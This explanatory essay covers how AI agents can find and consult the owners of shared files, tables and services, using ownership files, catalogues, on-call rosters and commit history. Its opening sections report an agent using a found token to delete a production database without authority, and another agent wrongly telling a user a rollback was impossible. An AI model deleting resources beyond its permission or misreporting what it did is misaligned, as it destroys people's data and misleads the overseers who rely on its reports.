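# Identifying and consulting the owners of a shared resource before an AI agent changes it

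## Shared resources, their owners and the people who depend on them

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands and change things as well as write text. Companies give agents ordinary office and engineering work, along with access to files, databases and servers that many people use. A careful employee asks around before deleting anything shared. To do the same, an agent has to work out whom to ask, whether the question is worth their time, and what to do with the answer or if none comes.

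On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database without identifying or consulting its owners. The fullest account is founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage, at the company's cloud host, Railway. It used an access token that it found in an unrelated file and that Crane had created to manage web domains. The volume, which held the live database, was gone nine seconds after the agent sent a single delete command. The next morning, customers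 arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations.

Crane first believed that his newest usable backup was three months old. By April 27 Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane on the main facts: the agent found a token on disk, nobody had told it to delete a database, and the volume was a production volume. Their agreement makes these facts more credible because the two men had opposite interests in who was blamed. The details of what the agent did beforehand still depend on Crane's account.

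They also rest on the agent's account. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, and that it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it may not be a reliable diagnosis, because the agent wrote it afterwards, on request, knowing how things had turned out. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess which answer a teenager had written, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. In 603 sessions the models blamed the text or the set-up only four times, and one model brought up stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of whatever produced the judgment. Guessing an author's age is very different from deleting a volume,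 so this does not show that the PocketOS confession was false, only that its frankness is no evidence that it was true. Agents do sometimes give wrong accounts of their own incidents. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that in 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a user's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

It is unclear whether staging and production shared the volume. In Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, a "volume instance" is a volume in a specific environment, while the delete command removes the volume itself and all its data. The two environments could therefore have shared a volume, but the agent may equally have picked the wrong one. The same documentation gives commands for listing a project's volumes and looking up an instance's details. In either case, such a lookup or one question to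 Crane would probably have exposed the mistake in time.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, later mistook a live database for a test one, and Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that backups saved only part of the data. Two anecdotes can't show how often such mistakes happen, so estimating that requires tests of agents and the incidents that AI developers log themselves.

### The parties to a change

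The PocketOS volume was a *shared resource*, meaning something that one party can change and another party owns or uses. A file, a table, a server, a code branch, a queue or a setting can be a shared resource. The *owner* is the person or group that takes responsibility for the resource, here PocketOS and in practice Crane. The rental firms were *dependents*. They relied on the volume without owning it, and most had surely never heard of it. The *requester* is the person the agent is doing the task for, here whoever at PocketOS had set it to work in staging.

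To *consult* an owner or a dependent is to ask them and take the answer into account before acting. To *notify* them is to tell them of a change without waiting for a reply before making it. The value of a notice depends on whether the change is a *reversible change*, one that somebody can fully undo within a known time and at a known cost. Until the week of the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab explains, a volume deleted from Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion by direct command took effect at once. A message to Crane at the moment of deletion would have left him two days to object in the first case and no time in the second. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The PocketOS data was eventually recovered, but the deletion was not reversible in this sense, because more than 30 hours afterwards Railway still could not tell Crane whether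 recovery was possible.

### Permission, authorship, responsibility and reliance

In a small firm, the same person may have the password to a system, have built it, be responsible for it and use it every day. In larger organisations, different people often fill these roles, so an agent that infers one role from another may ask the wrong person or ask nobody.

Permission is whatever the access system lets a party do. Crane says he had no idea that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes, and he complains that Railway offers no way to narrow a token's powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make it obvious which to pick, so PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that other people blamed Crane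 for giving the agent too much access, and that he answered that he had not given it access, but that the agent had found it. Whoever is right, nobody at PocketOS had decided that the agent should be able to delete the booking database, which it could do because of a default. Technical permission is thus weak evidence of anyone's consent, and some organisations write the distinction into their rules. San José State University's *Standard Asset Control* says the campus IT department must not own production business information unless it relates to computing operations, although the department's administrators can presumably alter much of it.

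Authorship is about who made a resource. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 papers from 2005 to 2022 and found 28 different definitions of ownership, several of which rely on authorship. The paper distinguishes the author, who wrote a piece of code, from its owners, the developers responsible for maintaining it over time. Colleagues review and rewrite code and staff move on, so the person who wrote the first version may no longer be involved.

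Most of that literature is about code. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) is more useful for tables and settings. It describes Ownesty, a system Facebook built to suggest owners for its software assets, including tables in its data warehouse. The paper defines an asset's owner as the set of people who take responsibility for it. That set may be one person or a whole department, and it may vary with the purpose, so that one group reviews changes to a program and another responds when it fails at night. If the set is empty, the asset is unowned. Unlike authorship, responsibility can pass to someone else. Facebook had about 100,000 scheduled data pipelines, an important type of asset, and counted roughly 10,000 changes of owner among them in four months, some of which came from a deliberate clean-up.

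In ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, an asset's owner is whoever has "approved management responsibility" for it, which need not mean legal ownership, as O'Reilly's *Risk Assessment for Asset Owners* explains. A companion standard, ISO 27002, calls for an inventory that names an owner for every information asset, according to O'Reilly's *Asset Management*. The named owner is usually the one responsible, but an inventory can still list an owner who is no longer willing to take responsibility or no longer exists. *Risk Assessment for Asset Owners* also warns that giving ownership to a part of an organisation can be ineffective in practice. New Zealand's GCSB (2025), which publishes the government's information security manual, holds a system's owner responsible for its overall operation but lets that owner delegate the day-to-day running.

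Reliance is the hardest of the four to see because it can arise without anyone's approval. An analyst who copies a table's name into a spreadsheet query now depends on that table, and the owner may never find out. Ahlgren and colleagues note that a change affects the people who own downstream components as well as the components themselves, and they list this among the problems that still need research.

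Suppose an online shop keeps its shipping rates in a settings file. A contractor who has since left wrote the file two years ago, and the payments team is now responsible for it. The platform engineers run the deployment system, so they can change any settings file in the company. The warehouse prints its parcel labels with software that looks up the rates in this file. An agent working under the platform engineers' account is about to rename a field in it. The platform engineers can tell the agent that the edit will go through. The contractor, if anyone can reach her, may remember why the field has such an odd name. The payments team can approve or reject the change. But only someone at the warehouse, or someone who has looked into the label software, knows that the rename will cause the next day's parcels to go out without postage. An agent that consulted only the payments team would have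 asked the right owner and still broken the labels, unless that team happened to know about the label software.

### What the requester's instruction settles

At PocketOS, a simple rule against deleting anything unless someone asks for it would have been enough. The agent's instructions, as it reproduced them for Crane, already included a similar rule, which forbade destructive commands on the code repository unless the user explicitly requested them. The agent deleted a volume, not a repository, but it conceded afterwards that this was worse.

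The rule helps less when someone does ask. A requester who tells an agent to cut storage costs has, on any ordinary reading, asked it to delete data, but the agent has to work out which data. Abdelwahab says that agents in general work from an interpretation of a task, and that this interpretation can drift. Even without drift, the agent can do exactly what the requester wanted and destroy something that belongs to another team.

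One reason to consult others before changing a shared resource is that a requester can pass on only the authority they have. Someone who wants a lower storage bill may own few of the tables that contribute to it. The other reason is that the requester may not know who depends on the resource. This is more fundamental, because even a requester who owns a table may have no idea who reads it.

Before changing a shared resource, an agent has to consider both whether the requester is entitled to ask for the change and whether they are in a position to know what it would break. The head of a data department may have authority over every table in the warehouse and still order the deletion of one she would have kept, had anyone told her about its users. Much of an agent's work doesn't call for this kind of inquiry. Employees act on their managers' instructions all day without checking their authority,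 and an agent that questioned every request would not be worth having. If the requester alone owns and uses a resource, such as a test branch or a scratch file, the agent needs only their instruction.

### The table events_daily_v1

In a hypothetical case, a requester asks an agent to cut storage costs in the company's data warehouse, the central database that staff use for analysis and reporting. The agent has permission to delete tables. It sorts them by size and finds events_daily_v1, which takes up 3 TB. The table's owner tag reads "growth-data". The warehouse's query log, which covers the past 14 days, shows no reads of the table. The name also makes the table look like a good candidate for deletion, since "v1" suggests that there is a later version.

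Everything the agent has seen so far is consistent with the table being abandoned. It has not seen that the company dissolved the growth-data team, or that a finance report reads events_daily_v1 once a quarter. If the agent deletes the table this afternoon, nothing will go wrong until the report fails some weeks later. The people who see it fail may never have known the table existed, and will have no obvious reason to connect the failure with a storage clean-up.

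The requester did ask for savings, and cannot help much with the rest. At PocketOS the owner was one message away. Here the agent would have to:

1. Find the owner. Some team may have inherited the tables of growth-data when the company broke it up, or perhaps none did.
2. Find the dependents, given that a fortnight without reads leaves eleven weeks of the quarter unaccounted for.
3. Decide whether to ask at all. A question takes up somebody's attention, and whether it is worth that depends on what the answer could change and on whether the agent has a reversible change available, such as moving the table to cheaper storage.
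4. Write a question that a person who has never heard of events_daily_v1 can answer.
5. Route it to someone who is able to answer and has a reason to, through a channel that they read.
6. Handle the reply, which may be a refusal, a vague "should be fine", a redirection to another team, or nothing at all.

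## Looking up the owner in ownership files, catalogues and on-call rosters

The quickest way to find an owner is to read an *ownership record*, a stored statement of who owns a resource. Most companies have several kinds, each with its own purpose. An ownership file lists who may approve a change to code, a service catalogue gives a team to contact, a cloud tag may exist only to help the finance department divide the bill, and an on-call roster shows who has to answer alarms tonight. These records can give different names for the same resource and all be correct. On GOV.UK's developer site, the entry for a repository called *terraform-govuk-infrastructure-sensitive* lists one chat channel, #govuk-platform-engineering-team, as the owner and another, #govuk-platform-support, as the recipient of automated alerts. An agent should therefore propose changes in the engineering channel and report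 faults in the support channel.

### How GitHub picks a code owner

An *ownership file* is a text file in a code repository that maps paths to the people or teams responsible for them. The code-hosting service GitHub calls its version CODEOWNERS. When someone opens a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues can review before it goes in), GitHub requests a review from the owners of the affected files.

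GitHub's *About code owners* sets out the rules for CODEOWNERS files. GitHub looks in the .github directory, then the root of the repository, then docs, and uses the first file it finds. A blog guide, tenthirtyam's *CODEOWNERS*, puts the root first, so an agent that relied on it could read the wrong file in a repository that has two. GitHub reads the copy on the branch that the change would go into. Each line has a path pattern followed by one or more owners. If several patterns match a path, only the owners on the last matching line apply.

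Suppose the online shop with the shipping-rates file has this CODEOWNERS file:

```
*                    @shop/platform
*.yaml               @shop/infrastructure
/config/             @shop/payments
/config/tax/         @shop/finance
/config/generated/
```

- `config/shipping-rates.yaml` matches the first three lines. The third is the last match, so payments owns the file, and GitHub sends nothing to platform or infrastructure.
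- `src/returns.py` matches only the asterisk, which stands for every file, so it falls to platform by default.
- `config/generated/prices.yaml` matches every line except the one for tax. The last line wins, and it has no owner, so anyone with write access can approve the change.

Without the first line, `src/returns.py` would match no pattern and GitHub would ask nobody to review it. Moving the `*.yaml` line to the bottom would make infrastructure the owner of the shipping rates, even though `/config/` looks more specific. An agent that uses the first match or the narrowest-looking pattern will therefore sometimes pick the wrong team.

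The meaning of a CODEOWNERS file also depends on the host. Later rules take precedence on both GitHub and GitLab, but GitLab also allows sections with their own headings (*Syntax of CODEOWNERS file*). According to tenthirtyam, a path listed without an owner in such a section inherits the heading's owner. On GitHub, the same entry means that the path has no owner.

Changes to certain files need approval from an owner listed in CODEOWNERS only if an administrator has made that approval compulsory, and one listed owner is then enough. Otherwise, as SSW points out, the file only suggests reviewers. Both rules apply only to pull requests. An agent that deletes a live table by running a command opens no pull request, so GitHub doesn't request a review, and the agent itself has to check the file. The person listed there reviews the code that builds the table and may have no say over the data in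 it.

Many repositories have no ownership file. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found one in only 675 (6.75%) of the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. These are mostly public projects, so the share inside companies could be quite different. Of the individual owners listed, 79% were outside their repository's hundred most frequent committers. The researchers sampled ten of these owners, and the sample suggests that some review more code than they write. Adopting an ownership file seems to shift reviewing to the listed owners. In the year after adoption, they did 26% more reviewing per pull request than in the year before, while the total amount of reviewing per pull request hardly changed.

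### Owners by directory: Chromium and Kubernetes

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has thousands of small ownership files instead of one. A directory can have a file named OWNERS, which lists the email addresses of people qualified to review changes there. Under the rules in Chromium's *Code Reviews*, each file also applies to the directories below it. To find who can approve a change, an agent collects the owners from every OWNERS file between the changed file's directory and the root. Owners listed higher up can still approve the change, whereas on GitHub a later match in the ownership file replaces an earlier one. But Chromium recommends asking the nearest owners, since people listed further up may know the code less well. A change that touches several directories needs approval from an owner of each.

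The search through parent directories stops at a line reading `set noparent`. Chromium allows this line only in approved cases, such as security review of the messages that pass between parts of the browser, so it is a sign that a specialist group has to agree to the change. A `per-file` line adds owners for files whose names match a pattern. Owners also use comments to limit what they will review, so an agent that strips comments before reading the file will miss those limits.

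In a CODEOWNERS file, an asterisk usually stands for every file, but in the owner's place in an OWNERS file it stands for every committer, meaning anyone with the right to submit code. Chromium's root OWNERS file uses it this way for README.md and some other files. An agent that confused the two meanings could conclude that a file has a particular owner when any committer may approve changes to it.

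The OWNERS files in Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, are modelled on Chromium's but divide owners into reviewers and approvers. According to Kubernetes' *OWNERS Files*, reviewers check whether the code is correct and well made, while approvers consider whether the project should accept the change, including its compatibility with older versions and its effect on other features. A program suggests at least two reviewers and one approver for each OWNERS file closest to the changed code, and the change can't go in until an approver for each of those files has agreed. An agent planning a deletion mainly needs an approver, because a reviewer can confirm that the deletion script is correct without considering whether the resource should be deleted.

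Kubernetes also keeps a list of "emeritus" approvers, people who used to approve changes in an area and have stepped back. They can no longer approve anything, and the software doesn't assign them work, but the project suggests consulting them for a second or better-informed opinion. Few other ownership records separate the people who can explain a resource from those who can decide about it.

### Catalogues and tags

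Ownership files cover code. For running services, databases and the interfaces between programs, a company may have a service catalogue, a searchable list of its software and who looks after each item. In Backstage, an open-source catalogue, every service must have an owner. Backstage's *Descriptor Format of Catalog Entities* defines the owner as the single entity, usually a team, that has ultimate responsibility for the item and the authority and capability to develop and maintain it. The owner is also the contact when something breaks. An owner in this sense is much closer to what an agent needs than someone with the right to review code.

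In Backstage, the owner field is mainly for display, and automated processes are not supposed to use it to assign authorisation in running systems. An agent can reasonably use the field to choose whom to ask, but it should not treat a deletion as approved just because the requester belongs to the team listed there.

An agent using a Backstage catalogue should get an entry's owner from the `ownedBy` relation, not from the entry's source file. Backstage generates this relation and treats it as authoritative because the owner may have come from somewhere else, such as a nearby CODEOWNERS file. The agent should also check where the name came from. If the catalogue took it from CODEOWNERS, agreement between the two is not extra evidence that the owner is correct.

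Data can have owners in the same way. The *Resource Spec* from Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, applies Backstage's definition to catalogued resources. The facility fills in its lists of users and groups automatically, which should help keep them current, but somebody still has to decide who owns each resource. Data catalogues have similar fields for tables and reports. The listed owner may be the person who decides what the data means or the engineer who maintains the pipeline, and only the person who decides its meaning is likely to know whether the company still needs it.

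Cloud tags are even less strictly controlled. A tag is a label with a key and a value, such as `owner: growth-data` or `cost-centre: 4410`. The value is usually free text, so someone can enter a team that doesn't exist unless the company has added its own check. Many companies use tags to divide up the cloud bill, so the tag may only show whose budget pays for the resource. That is a poor basis for deleting it, because the budget holder gains from the saving and may not know who uses the data.

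### Finding the person on duty

An *on-call roster* is a schedule naming who must respond to urgent problems with a service at a given time. Reading it takes several lookups, which GitLab's *API call to retrieve user on-call*, a proposal for a new feature, lays out for a software project. For a resource such as the shop's shipping rates, the agent would:

1. Find the service that the resource belongs to, normally from a catalogue entry or a tag.
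2. Find the service's escalation policy. *Escalation* means passing an unanswered question to the next person or level in a set order, and the policy is that order written down.
3. Read the first level of the policy, which may give a person or a schedule.
4. If it gives a schedule, find whose shift covers the present moment.

Alerting software can do most of this lookup in one request. According to API Evangelist, PagerDuty, a widely used alerting product, defines an on-call entry as an unbroken period during which a user is on call for a given policy. BlinkOps shows a sample reply that links one engineer to a schedule called "Daily Engineering Rotation" and a policy called "Engineering Escalation Policy". Rootly's *List on-calls* returns people grouped by level and can filter by service or team. If the resource's tag is wrong, though, the lookup will lead to a real engineer who is on duty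 for something else.

The result of an on-call lookup can also mislead in smaller ways. A tool that reads only the regular rota will miss someone covering a colleague's shift. The PagerDuty tool in Mintlify's *list oncalls* shows the substitute. Atlassian's equivalent can return a team, or another escalation nested inside the first, where an agent might expect a person. Grafana returns everyone the policy would alert before its first waiting period, which may be several people. Datadog's *Get on-call responders for a schedule* gives the previous and next responders as well as the current one, so the agent has to pick the right entry. Rootly gives times in UTC unless the caller asks for another zone, which matters close to a handover.

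Looking at a roster disturbs nobody. Whether to page the person it names is a separate decision.

### Why the person on call may be unable to approve a deletion

An engineer on the on-call roster has a duty to respond when something breaks. They may also have wide technical permissions, because an urgent repair can't wait for someone to grant access. But permission to act in an emergency does not make them the owner of everything the service stores.

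Chromium's written rules let its active "sheriffs", the engineers on duty to keep the code building and passing its tests, bypass the usual owners only for changes needed for that work or for a release, such as undoing a recent change or fixing a test. Even then, a sheriff's own change needs a second committer, or an automatic check if it only undoes an earlier one. The reasons for letting a sheriff bypass the owners don't extend to deleting something, because deletion is a new decision, while undoing a change returns the code to a state its owners had already accepted.

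If a data warehouse's disk fills up overnight, the engineer on call may well have the authority to add storage or pause a job, but probably can't say whether finance still needs a table from a team that no longer exists. The engineer can answer other useful questions, such as how long a deleted table stays recoverable.

In many companies, though, the team that owns a service is also on call for it, so the person on duty may be able to approve the deletion, or at least knows who can. An agent can check by comparing the owner listed in the catalogue with the team that staffs the roster. If they match, the engineer on duty is a sensible contact; otherwise the agent needs someone from the owning team.

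### When no rule matches, or only the catch-all does

A missing record is easy to detect. The agent applies the file's rules to the path and finds that none match, or opens the catalogue and finds no entry. The harder problem is getting people to fill the gap, and the UK's Ministry of Justice does this by force for part of its infrastructure. It describes the check in Ministry of Justice's *Enforce CODEOWNERS for Terraform Environments*. Terraform is a tool that creates servers, networks and similar resources from text files. Whenever someone pushes a change, a script:

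1. finds the CODEOWNERS file, and stops with an error if there is none;
2. keeps only the patterns that begin with `terraform/envs/`, the directory for live and test environments;
3. lists the files in that directory that differ between the latest commit and the one before it;
4. works out which projects those files belong to;
5. compares each project with the patterns;
6. fails if any project has no match, which blocks the job until somebody adds a line.

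Because of the second step, a single asterisk at the top of the file does not count. Somebody has to write a rule for that part of the repository, although a broad one such as `terraform/envs/*` would probably be enough.

The check tests only the patterns, not the owners listed beside them, so a line naming a team that the ministry dissolved years ago would pass. It also runs only on projects that someone has just changed, so an unowned project that nobody touches stays unowned, and those are the projects an agent on a clean-up job will come across. If somebody pushes several commits together, the comparison in the third step appears to cover only the last one. The check still makes someone responsible for a missing owner on the day they change the project, when they probably know who the owner should be.

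By contrast, another team in the same ministry replaced compulsory review by code owners with review by any other member of the ministry's GitHub organisation, so that teams could keep sharing support work (Ministry of Justice, *ADR 005*). This is reasonable for a group whose members cover for one another, but an approval in those repositories shows only that a second person looked at the change.

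A catch-all rule is harder to interpret because it names an owner for every file. Of the 645 CODEOWNERS files that Lulla and colleagues found and could read, 410 contained the catch-all, a single asterisk, and in 244 it was the only rule. In a small project with one maintainer, the catch-all may be accurate. In a large company, it often means that nobody has claimed the file and a central team is the fallback. Kubernetes lists directories without their own OWNERS files among its bad examples, because too many changes then go to the owners at the root. An agent should record which line produced the name. If it was the catch-all, the agent can ask that team who the owner is, rather than asking it to approve a deletion.

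### Dissolved teams, departed staff and copied tags

If a line in CODEOWNERS names a user or team that doesn't exist or lacks write access, GitHub assigns no owner. Its documentation doesn't mention any fallback to an earlier line. Both SSW and tenthirtyam warn that the pull request shows no error. An agent can get a list of the errors in a CODEOWNERS file from GitHub with a single command, and SSW advises checking this list whenever someone leaves a team. The list should include a deleted team, but presumably not a team with no members, so the agent also has to look up who is in the team.

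If the listed owner is a person, the agent can check whether their account is still active and when they last did any work. Such a test can easily flag the wrong people, as Chromium's developers found. Hara (2022), in *Inactive OWNERS cleanup*, counted 4,531 OWNERS files containing 6,850 names. The project had removed about 500 inactive owners a year earlier. Hara proposed removing anyone who had done nothing in their directory for six months while others made at least a hundred changes there, which produced 85 names. A colleague, Christian Dullweber, checked the first ten and found people on long leave, as well as active owners who had said they covered only some of the files.

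Hara then settled on a stricter test: no commits or reviews anywhere in Chromium for twelve months, with the other owners asked to confirm that the person was not on leave. The test identified 320 people, nearly 5% of the 6,850 names, and the true share is higher if some people are listed in several files. Another colleague, Glen Robertson, had run a similar search and found many accounts that no longer existed, or perhaps never had. Chromium had cleaned up its records only a year before. It now removes inactive owners regularly and lets people who were on leave put themselves back.

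The first test counted inactivity only where there had been something to do, and that rule is worth copying. If nobody has needed to change a resource for a year, the owner's silence in that time means nothing. When a table has had little recent activity, an agent should therefore check whether the owner has been active anywhere in the company, as in Hara's second test, and then look for a leave message before concluding that the owner is gone.

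Lulla and colleagues provide rougher evidence from GitHub. They checked the 2022 to 2024 activity of ten listed owners from outside the top hundred committers. The owners' records varied widely, and three had no commits, pull requests or reviews. Ten people are too few to estimate how often listed owners are inactive. In a larger sample, the researchers took the latest suitable pull request that touched an owned file from each of 162 repositories. A listed owner had reviewed, approved or merged about 40% of these pull requests. The ownership entries for the other 60% aren't all out of date, since an owner who is still around may let a colleague do the review, and the researchers may have missed some team members because GitHub doesn't make team membership public. The figure still gives an agent reason not to assume that the listed owner will be the one who replies.

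Both studies are about code, where a wrong owner name soon delays someone's review. Owner tags on data tables are probably less accurate, because errors in them don't hold up anyone's work. Where data assets change owners as often as the Ownesty study found at Facebook, a tag that someone entered once and never checked again could be out of date within a few months.

A copied owner tag may have been wrong from the start. An engineer might reuse the script that created one table, changing the table's name but forgetting the owner line, or a template might put the same owner on everything it creates. The team named in the tag exists and answers messages, so none of the checks above will find the mistake. The agent can look at what else has the same tag. If `owner: growth-data` appears on a payroll archive, a test server and forty tables that one script created on the same afternoon, the tag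 is weak evidence of who owns any of them. The quickest check is to ask the team whether it recognises the resource.

### Reading the tag on events_daily_v1

The owner tag on events_daily_v1 is "growth-data". This doesn't identify a person, so the agent looks the name up in Backstage, the company's catalogue. Backstage has a group called growth-data, but it has no members.

An empty group is a valid entry in Backstage, which makes the list of members optional. An automatic check might not catch the problem. Roadie's *Ensuring a group owner is present in each catalog info file* describes one that growth-data would pass, because it tests whether each component has an owner and whether that owner is a group in the catalogue.

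Before concluding that the group has no members, the agent should check its subgroups, because the members field lists only direct members. It should also check the relations Backstage has computed, not just the group's source file, because Backstage treats those relations as authoritative. In this case, neither check finds any members.

The entry may still contain leads. A Backstage group can have one parent group, and if the company recorded a parent for growth-data, the people there are likely to know where its work went. Being above the old team in the hierarchy does not make them the table's owners. The entry may also give a group email address. A message to it could be lost or go unread, so the agent should not treat silence as consent. If the directory keeps past membership, former members who are still at the company could explain what the table was for. Like Kubernetes' emeritus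 approvers, they would be speaking from memory and could not authorise the table's deletion.

The roster also lists an on-call engineer for the warehouse service, which the table belongs to. This engineer can tell the agent how long a deleted table stays recoverable but has never dealt with growth-data's tables.

The tag would look the same whether or not another team had inherited growth-data's tables. An agent that took "no members" to mean "no owner" might delete the table when another team owns it and somebody forgot to update the tag.

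## Inferring the owner from commit history, reviews and chat

When the ownership records run out, somebody has to work out the owner from other traces. Kumar, in *Update development guidelines for codeowners*, a change to GitLab's company handbook, suggests four things an engineer can do when it is unclear who owns something:

- ask in an open team channel;
- tag an engineering or product manager to investigate;
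- read the history of the code to find recent contributors;
- check the documentation for ownership information.

The handbook doesn't put these in order, but it makes sense for an agent to read the history and documentation first, then go to a channel or a manager with a few possible names. Questions take up people's time, whereas an agent can read on its own, in a minute, what might take an engineer an hour. Under the same guidelines, engineers should say openly when they are unsure who the owner is. An agent should do that too, because its reading can only produce a guess.

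### What git log and git blame show

The *commit history* of a repository records who changed which lines, and when. Each commit is a set of changes saved together with a short note. Git, which most software teams use to keep this history, offers two main views of it. `git log`, given the path of a file or folder, lists the commits that changed it, newest first, with the author, date and note of each. This makes it the better guide to who has worked on a file over the years. `git blame` prints the current file with the commit that last changed each line, which is more useful for finding someone who can explain one odd line.

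`git blame` and `git log` can both mislead. If an engineer re-indents a file, `git blame` lists them as the last author of every line in it, unless the agent adds `-w` to ignore whitespace changes. If a file has been renamed, `git log` on the new path stops at the rename and misses the people who built the file, unless the agent adds `--follow`. Blame also doesn't show who wrote lines that have since been deleted, or who deleted them.

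Commit history is most useful for finding which change caused a fault. Under GitLab's *Engineering Workflow*, when automated tests start failing, engineers first ask Duo, the company's AI assistant, to find the change responsible. If Duo can't, they look through recent commits and the history and blame views themselves. The commit that broke the tests is in the log, but the file's owner may not be, because a team can take over a file without changing it.

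### Why researchers treat authors as owners

Much research on ownership starts from the commit history anyway. Of the 79 studies that Koana and colleagues reviewed, 60 treated the problem as one of sharing out responsibility among the people who had edited the code. The commonest method, in 31 studies, gives each developer a weight:

`weight = the developer's changes to the file / everyone's changes to the file`

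Suppose the contractor changed 160 lines of the online shop's shipping-rates file over its life, and an engineer on the payments team changed 40. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Some studies name a single owner, for example anyone with more than 75% of the edits, which here would be the departed contractor. Other teams instead practise collective ownership, where every member is responsible for all the code, so any single name taken from the history would be arbitrary.

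The studies most often used these measures to explain the number of bugs and the number of failures after release. A measure that helps to predict bugs doesn't necessarily identify the person who has the authority to approve a deletion. Even the link with bugs seems to vary between companies. When Koana and colleagues repeated earlier analyses on nine projects at Brightsquid, a healthcare software firm, they did not find the strong connection between minor contributors and bugs that others had reported.

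Authors are still worth finding for what they know about the code. One study in the review found that developers fixed bugs they had introduced much faster than other people did. Those bugs may have been easier to fix, but the result is consistent with authors remembering their code.

### Ownesty: logs, shortlists and human confirmation

Tables and settings may have no commit history, so Facebook's Ownesty system uses a wider range of evidence. Ahlgren and colleagues write that it mainly considers four types of owner: an individual, a team under a director, a team under a manager, and an on-call rotation. Individuals and on-call rotations matter most in practice.

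Ownesty gets its evidence from logs that other tools keep for other purposes, such as a database administration tool's record of who took what action and when. It also reads the assets themselves, such as a line in a build file that names an on-call team. It turns this evidence into measurements, which differ by asset type because the signs of ownership for a source file don't help with a table. Simple rules then narrow thousands of employees to between 3 and 100 plausible candidates, and a model ranks them. The model is trained on past cases in which a person accepted or rejected a suggested owner.

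Facebook's engineers favoured decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, because they wanted people to be able to follow the reasoning. They mention a limit of about five levels as one way to keep a tree readable. Each suggestion goes to a person with an explanation. If the person accepts it, the record changes. The answer becomes new training data whether the person accepts or rejects the suggestion.

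An agent without such a system can still use two of its methods. It can search administrative logs for people who have looked after a table, for example by granting access to it, changing how long its data is kept or repairing a failed load. It can also tell each person why it picked them, as in "You repaired this table's load in March", because they can't confirm or correct a ranking that comes without reasons.

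Up to a tenth of Facebook's pipelines changed owners in four months, which gives an idea of how fast such inferences go out of date. At that rate, about a quarter would have a new owner within a year. This is a high estimate, since the changes made in the clean-up presumably corrected old mistakes rather than reflecting real handovers.

The paper gives no accuracy figures for Ownesty, so it is harder to say how well it works. According to the paper, some assets have no very suitable owner, for instance because the best candidates have just left, and others have several candidates who are about equally good. The paper also notes that people reject, delegate and escalate suggestions for reasons that are not all factual. For example, a manager may know that her team built a pipeline and still refuse to take it back.

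### Meta's test of a history-based recommender

Better numbers exist for a related problem, choosing who should review a code change. Meta has a tool that suggests reviewers for each change. The version in use until 2022 relied heavily on who had last modified the lines being changed. Engineers complained that it picked the wrong people, and the code review team found that it was suggesting people who had edited the files but had since moved to other projects.

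When Meta replaced its code reviewer recommender, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues split 82,000 changes at random between the old and new versions in spring 2022 (*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2023). They counted a recommendation as accurate if at least one suggested person later commented on the change or acted on it, for example by accepting it. Accuracy rose from 59.05% to 73.24% with three suggestions, and from 43.40% to 52.54% with only the top one. Reviews took no longer than before, and reviewers didn't spend measurably less time on each change.

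The new model used eight measurements. The most important was how long the candidate had spent looking at the author's other changes in the previous 90 days, which accounted for 33.89% of the model's feature importance (each measurement's share of the total uncertainty the model removed). The second was the number of reviews the candidate had been given, at 31.28%. The number of the candidate's past changes that edited the same files accounted for only 4.91%.

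The experiment predicted who would actually review a change, so it doesn't show that authorship is almost no evidence of ownership. Someone who often reads a colleague's work is likely to review the next piece of it, whoever owns the file. Of the paper's eight measurements, only past authorship is defined by the files in the change. The rest describe how active a reviewer the candidate is, or how well they know the person asking. An agent that ranked people this way would tend to find the requester's close colleagues, who may have nothing to do with the table the requester wants to delete. Feature importance also understates the value of a measurement that overlaps with others, and people who write a lot of code in an area probably review a lot there too.

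The experiment does support a narrower point. A recommender built mostly on old edits kept naming people who had moved on, at a company with good data and every reason to get it right. And even the better model had no hit among its three names for about 27% of changes. (Rigby and colleagues ran two later experiments, on reviewers' workload and on requests sent to whole teams, which are about picking from a list of candidates more than drawing one up.)

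### A ranking that discounts old commits

The obvious repair is to count recent commits for more than old ones. One simple way is to let a commit's weight halve every 180 days:

`score = sum over all commits of 0.5^(age in days / 180)`

Suppose the agent looking into events_daily_v1 finds the folder of code that fills the old growth-data tables. Three accounts have made commits there. For simplicity, each account's commits are all the same age.

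| Account | Commits | Age in days | Weight per commit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 720 | 0.0625 | 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 90 | 0.707 | 4.2 |
| An AI agent's account | 12 | 30 | 0.891 | 10.7 |

With the discount, the AI agent ranks first by a wide margin and B ranks above A. A raw count would have put A far ahead.

The order of A and B depends on the 180-day half-life, which is an arbitrary choice. With any half-life longer than about 230 days, A scores higher than B. The Facebook figures weakly support a longer half-life, because at that rate of turnover half the pipelines would change owner in a little over two years. An agent should therefore not give much weight to a gap like the one between 2.5 and 4.2. It can try a few half-lives, keep every name that ranks near the top in any of them, and then read the commits.

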